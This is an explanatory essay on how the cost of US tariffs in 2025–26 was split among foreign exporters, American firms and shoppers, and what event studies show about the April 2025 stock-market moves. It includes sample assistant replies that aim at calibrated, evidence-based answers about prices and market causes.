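The Kiel Institute's *America's own goal* (2026), the press release for the brief, says that "importers and consumers" bear the 96%. That phrase doesn't explain how they divide it, and the figure is often misread as the share that shoppers paid. The border estimate is the same whether a shop that pays $10 more for a lamp charges $10 more, or charges $4 more and loses $6 of profit.

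*Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) used daily prices for 359,104 products from five large American retailers. It identified where each product was made, using AI where the product code didn't reveal it, and compared prices with their trend before the tariffs. By October 2025, imported goods cost 6.2% more than they would have on that trend, and domestic goods 3.6% more. The paper estimated that 24% of the tariff rate had passed into shop prices.

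This doesn't mean that shoppers paid 24% of the cost, because the tariff applies to the price at the border, and a shop price also covers rent, wages and transport. Suppose a lamp costs $50 at the border and $100 in the shop. A 20% tariff adds $10 to the shop's costs. If 24% of the rate passes through, the shop price rises by 4.8%, or $4.80, so the shopper pays a little under half of the tariff. Cavallo and colleagues estimated that shoppers paid up to 43% of the cost and American firms paid the rest.

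Minton, Ray and Somale (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, got a higher figure in *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time*. They calculated how much prices in each category of goods would rise if firms passed on every dollar of tariff, then checked whether prices had risen most in the most exposed categories. Seven months after a tariff change, prices had risen by about that full amount, though with a wide margin of error. The economists also think goods sell for 2.7 times their border price on average, not twice. If so, Cavallo's 24% would mean that shoppers had paid about 65% of the cost by October 2025.

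Firms' own accounts are consistent with businesses and their customers sharing the cost of the tariffs. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that in 2025 about 80% of small businesses in goods and retail passed on at least some of their higher import costs, about 60% absorbed some, and many did both.

Tariffs also raise the prices of goods made in America. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports raises the prices of consumer goods by about 2.6% within a year. About 1.7 points come from the imports themselves, 0.8 from American manufacturers that use imported parts, and 0.2 from American manufacturers that raise their prices because their foreign competitors have become more expensive. The manufacturers receive that last increase, so it adds nothing to government revenue from the tariff.

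### Higher prices and lasting inflation

Minton and colleagues estimated that by February 2026 the tariffs had raised the prices of goods other than food and energy by 3.1%. These goods make up about a quarter of spending outside food and energy, so overall prices outside food and energy rose by about 0.8% as a result. Cavallo and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.76 percentage points, on the whole consumer price index by October 2025.

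Those figures could be too high. Minton and colleagues' main method compares heavily taxed goods with lightly taxed ones in the same month. If tariffs also held down all prices by leaving households with less to spend, the comparison would not capture that effect. When they dropped the month-by-month comparison, their estimate halved to about 0.4%. They cite two historical studies that are consistent with tariffs holding down prices in this way, but warn that cheaper oil or other events of 2025 could explain the difference.

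A tariff can raise inflation temporarily but leave prices higher afterward. Suppose prices would have risen 2% a year anyway, and a tariff adds 0.8% during the first year. Inflation is 2.8% that year and 2% the next. But a basket of goods that started at $100 costs about $104.86 after two years, instead of $104.04, and it stays more expensive. So a user who says tariff inflation is over and a user who says tariffs are still making things expensive can both be right.

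The tariffs took time to affect consumer prices. *The Slow Climb* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler, 2026) found that retail prices rose gradually through 2025, and that goods from China cost 8.5% more in December than a year earlier. Minton and colleagues thought the tariffs imposed up to November 2025 had almost fully passed through to prices by February 2026. Yet in a New York Fed survey published in July 2026, nearly half of the firms in the region that had paid tariffs still planned to raise prices because of them. New tariffs also keep restarting the process.

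The date of the question therefore matters. According to New York Fed research described in *Tariffs added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation, New York Fed finds* (Almazora, 2026), tariffs were adding 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation in February 2026, and goods prices would have fallen almost 1% without them. The researchers expected the effect to shrink to about 2 points by August because of the Supreme Court's ruling. In the year to August, energy prices rose 16.3% and overall inflation was 3.4%. An assistant that blamed tariffs alone for the inflation of late 2026 would be giving an outdated answer.

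### The administration's case

Some evidence supports the administration. The share of the tariff cost that exporters absorbed rose from 6% to 14% during 2025, as one would expect if foreign firms gradually accepted lower prices to keep their American customers. But the 14% is for a single month, and Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, using data to February 2026, still found that about 90% of the cost passed into import prices.

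Supporters also say that economists predicted a disaster that never came. They note that the United States avoided the recession many banks had warned of, and that inflation in 2025 was fairly mild. In *A Review of Tariffs & the Economy*, Jensen (2026) describes this argument and replies that the forecasts kept changing because the tariffs did. He puts the average rate at 28% just after Liberation Day and at 14–16% by early 2026, so what happened under the lower rate can't disprove a forecast made for the higher one. He adds that cheap oil and higher productivity hid part of the tariffs' effect on prices.

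Both points are fair, and so is the complaint that some critics overstated the effect on shoppers. If Cavallo and colleagues are right, American firms were still paying more than half of the cost of the tariffs in October 2025. But none of this supports the claim that foreigners pay most of it.

Trump's other aims were to bring manufacturing back and raise money. Wiseman reports that monthly tariff revenue peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025. Whether the tariffs have led more factories to open is a separate question.

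### What economists and the public think

The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) says that the economists on its panels generally expect protectionism to raise prices and slow growth, but are often unsure by how much. In a 2018 poll, 94% of the economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that global supply chains had probably made tariffs substantially more costly than they would have been 25 years earlier, and the rest were uncertain. An assistant shouldn't cite this as 94% of economists saying that Trump's tariffs raised prices in 2025, because the statement compared the costs of tariffs in two periods. The studies of actual prices are better evidence of that effect.

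Americans of both parties noticed higher prices. YouGov (2026) asked in January 2026 whether Trump's tariffs had increased the prices people paid.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased prices | 88% | 65% | 54% |
| Increased them a lot | 71% | 43% | 18% |

Most Republicans and most Democrats thus agreed about the direction of the effect on prices, even though a Republican president had imposed the tariffs. The parties differed far more about its size. An overall effect of less than 1% is probably not what most people mean by "a lot", although someone who had just bought furniture could reasonably say that prices had risen a lot.

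People may also attribute costs to tariffs where few tariffs apply. *CFR Poll Shows Americans Across Party Lines Tie Tariffs to Affordability* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes another January poll, in which 80% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said that trade affected their medical costs. Trump had by then threatened tariffs on medicines but had mostly not imposed them. An assistant may need to correct a user who blames tariffs for too much as well as one who thinks they did nothing.

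### An answer about prices

Suppose a user asks, "Are tariffs making things more expensive, or are other countries paying for them?" An assistant could reply:

> Tariffs have made things more expensive for Americans. Foreign exporters absorbed only about a tenth of the cost in 2025, and American companies and shoppers paid the rest. It's less clear how they split it, but shoppers' share seems to have grown. By early 2026 the tariffs had probably raised overall consumer prices by between half a percent and one percent, and prices of goods such as furniture by more. The Supreme Court ended many of those tariffs in February 2026 and others have replaced them, so the effect today may be different. Energy has also pushed up prices this year. Whether the tariffs are worth it depends on how much you value the revenue and the protection for American manufacturers.

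The reply states the direction of the effect firmly because researchers using shipping records, customs data and shop prices all found the same one. It gives only a rough size because a reasonable change of method can halve the estimate.

The evidence has largely settled whether Americans or foreign countries pay for tariffs. Telling the user that some economists think one and some the other would be false balance, and would teach them less than most Republicans and Democrats already know. The reply should present two sides later, when it covers how firms and shoppers divided the cost and whether the policy was worth it.

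### The stock market in April 2025

Share prices depend on the earnings investors expect and how much risk they're willing to take. Important, unexpected news can move prices within seconds. Economists therefore use event studies, which measure how far prices move in a short period around an announcement. The shorter the period, the less likely it is that something else caused the move.

Trump announced the Liberation Day tariffs just after the New York market closed on 2 April 2025. The table shows how the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, moved afterwards.

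| Date | Main tariff news | Change in S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | First trading day after the announcement | −4.8% |
| 4 April | China announces retaliation | −6.0% |
| 7 April | A false report of a pause | −0.2% |
| 8 April | The White House says higher tariffs on China will go ahead | −1.6% |
| 9 April | Trump pauses most of the higher rates for 90 days | +9.5% |
| 10 April | The White House clarifies that China faces a total of 145% | −3.5% |

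The 4.8% fall straight after the announcement is strong evidence that the tariffs caused it, since the market usually moves by less than 1% in a day. The evidence is much stronger because shares recovered most of their losses on 9 April, within hours of Trump withdrawing many of the tariffs. Shares in companies that rely on foreign factories also fell furthest on 3 April. Nike, which makes about half of its shoes in Vietnam, lost 14%.

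The most convincing detail is the market's response to a false report. On the morning of 7 April, a report spread that Trump was considering a 90-day pause, and the market rose several per cent in minutes. The White House denied the report, and most of the gain disappeared. Neither policy nor company earnings had changed, so it's hard to think of a cause other than investors' beliefs about tariffs.

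The fall in share prices reflects how much worse the tariffs were than investors expected, so its size doesn't measure the harm that tariffs do. Suppose investors had thought there was a 50% chance of a tariff that would cut companies' value by 10%. Shares would already have fallen by about 5% before the announcement, and would fall only about another 5% after it. If the tariff never came, they would rise by about 5%, back to where they started. Shares could soar on 9 April, while a 10% tariff on most countries stayed in place, because investors had feared worse.

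The event study also can't explain the months that followed. The S&P 500 reached a new record by the end of June 2025 with many of the tariffs still in force. By then investors had also learned about trade deals, company profits and enormous spending on AI, and nobody can separate the effect of tariffs from these by looking at the index. The record is therefore not proof that tariffs were harmless, though some people took it that way.

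### Why most days have no clear cause

Share prices move even on days when nothing like Liberation Day happens, which is most days. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1989) tested how much of this movement news could explain. It first compared monthly American share returns from 1926 to 1985 with the unexpected part of changes in industrial production, inflation, interest rates and other economic figures. These surprises could explain at most about a third of the variation in returns.

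They then looked at important political and world events, such as wars and elections. The market moved up or down by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. Big news does matter, but usually not enough to explain the remaining market movements.

Finally, they listed the 50 largest daily moves between 1946 and 1987 and looked up how the *New York Times* had explained each one. Some had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but many didn't. After a fall of 6.7% in September 1946, the *Times* reported that there was no basic reason for it. When the market fell by more than 20% on 19 October 1987, the explanations included worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, which investors had known about for months.

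Baker, Bloom, Davis and Sammon (2021) studied newspapers much more systematically in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* They collected about 6,200 large daily moves in 16 countries, using a threshold of 2.5% for the United States. For each move, readers recorded the cause given in the next day's newspaper and how clear the explanation was. Government policy, mainly on interest rates and public spending, accounted for a larger share of rises than of falls. Explanations have become clearer over the past century, and markets were calmer after moves with a clear cause than after moves with an unclear one.

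The readers' clarity ratings predicted what markets did next, which suggests that the ratings are meaningful. But a newspaper's explanation still doesn't test what caused a move. Reporters have to write something by the evening, and the same news can fit either a rise or a fall. After strong employment figures, for example, they can attribute a fall in shares to fear of higher interest rates, or a rise to relief about the economy. The study also covers only large moves, and explanations for a fall of half a per cent are likely to be worse.

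An assistant that searches the web will find such explanations for every trading day, often repeated by several outlets. The repetition adds little evidence, because most reporters read the same headlines and talk to the same analysts. The assistant should check whether the news came out just before the move, whether it was a surprise, and whether share prices moved most at the companies it affected most.

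### Whether presidents deserve credit for the market

Presidents like to take credit when share prices rise. In January 2024, while Joe Biden was in office, Trump said that shares were going up because investors expected him to win the election. In April 2025, when he was president and shares had fallen, he said it was Biden's stock market. Biden also celebrated record highs during his term.

Share returns during a president's term can prove little about the president's policies, because luck affects them so much. American shares' annual returns have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so over a four-year term, luck alone typically moves the average annual return by about 18 ÷ √4 = 9 points. If a president's policies really added 2 points a year, which would be a great achievement, we couldn't distinguish that effect from luck. To reduce the luck to 1 point, so that a 2-point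 effect would stand out, we'd need 18² = 324 years of data under the same policies.

Combining many presidents doesn't solve the problem. Pástor and Veronesi (2020), in *Political Cycles and Stock Returns*, found that between 1927 and 2015 American shares beat safe investments by 10.7% a year under Democratic presidents and fell slightly short of them under Republicans. They argue that this gap may be due to when Democrats are elected rather than to better policies. Voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is weak and people are frightened of risk, which is also when shares are cheap and later returns are high.

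An assistant can sometimes say that a president's announcement moved the market on a particular day, as in April 2025, but it should almost never say that a president caused the market's performance over a year or a term.

### An answer about share prices

Suppose the S&P 500 has fallen by 0.7%, no major news has come out, and a user asks, "Why did the stock market drop today? Is it the president's fault?" An assistant could reply:

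> Nobody knows, and there may not be a single reason. The S&P 500 fell by 0.7%, which is quite normal, and no major news came out just before it fell. Some reports mention worries about interest rates, but investors had the same worries yesterday, when shares rose. There's no good evidence that the president caused it. You can also learn very little about how the economy is doing from a fall this small.

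Some users will find this reply unsatisfying, but a list of possible reasons would give them the impression that someone had worked out why shares fell. They will still learn from the reply that the drop was ordinary, which is probably what a worried investor most needs to know.

An assistant should say "nobody knows" only after checking the evidence. If the user had asked on 3 April 2025 why shares were falling, that reply would have been badly wrong. The assistant should have said that shares fell mainly because Trump had announced much higher tariffs than investors expected. If asked about the rise on 9 April, it should say that he caused most of it by pausing many of the tariffs that had caused the fall.
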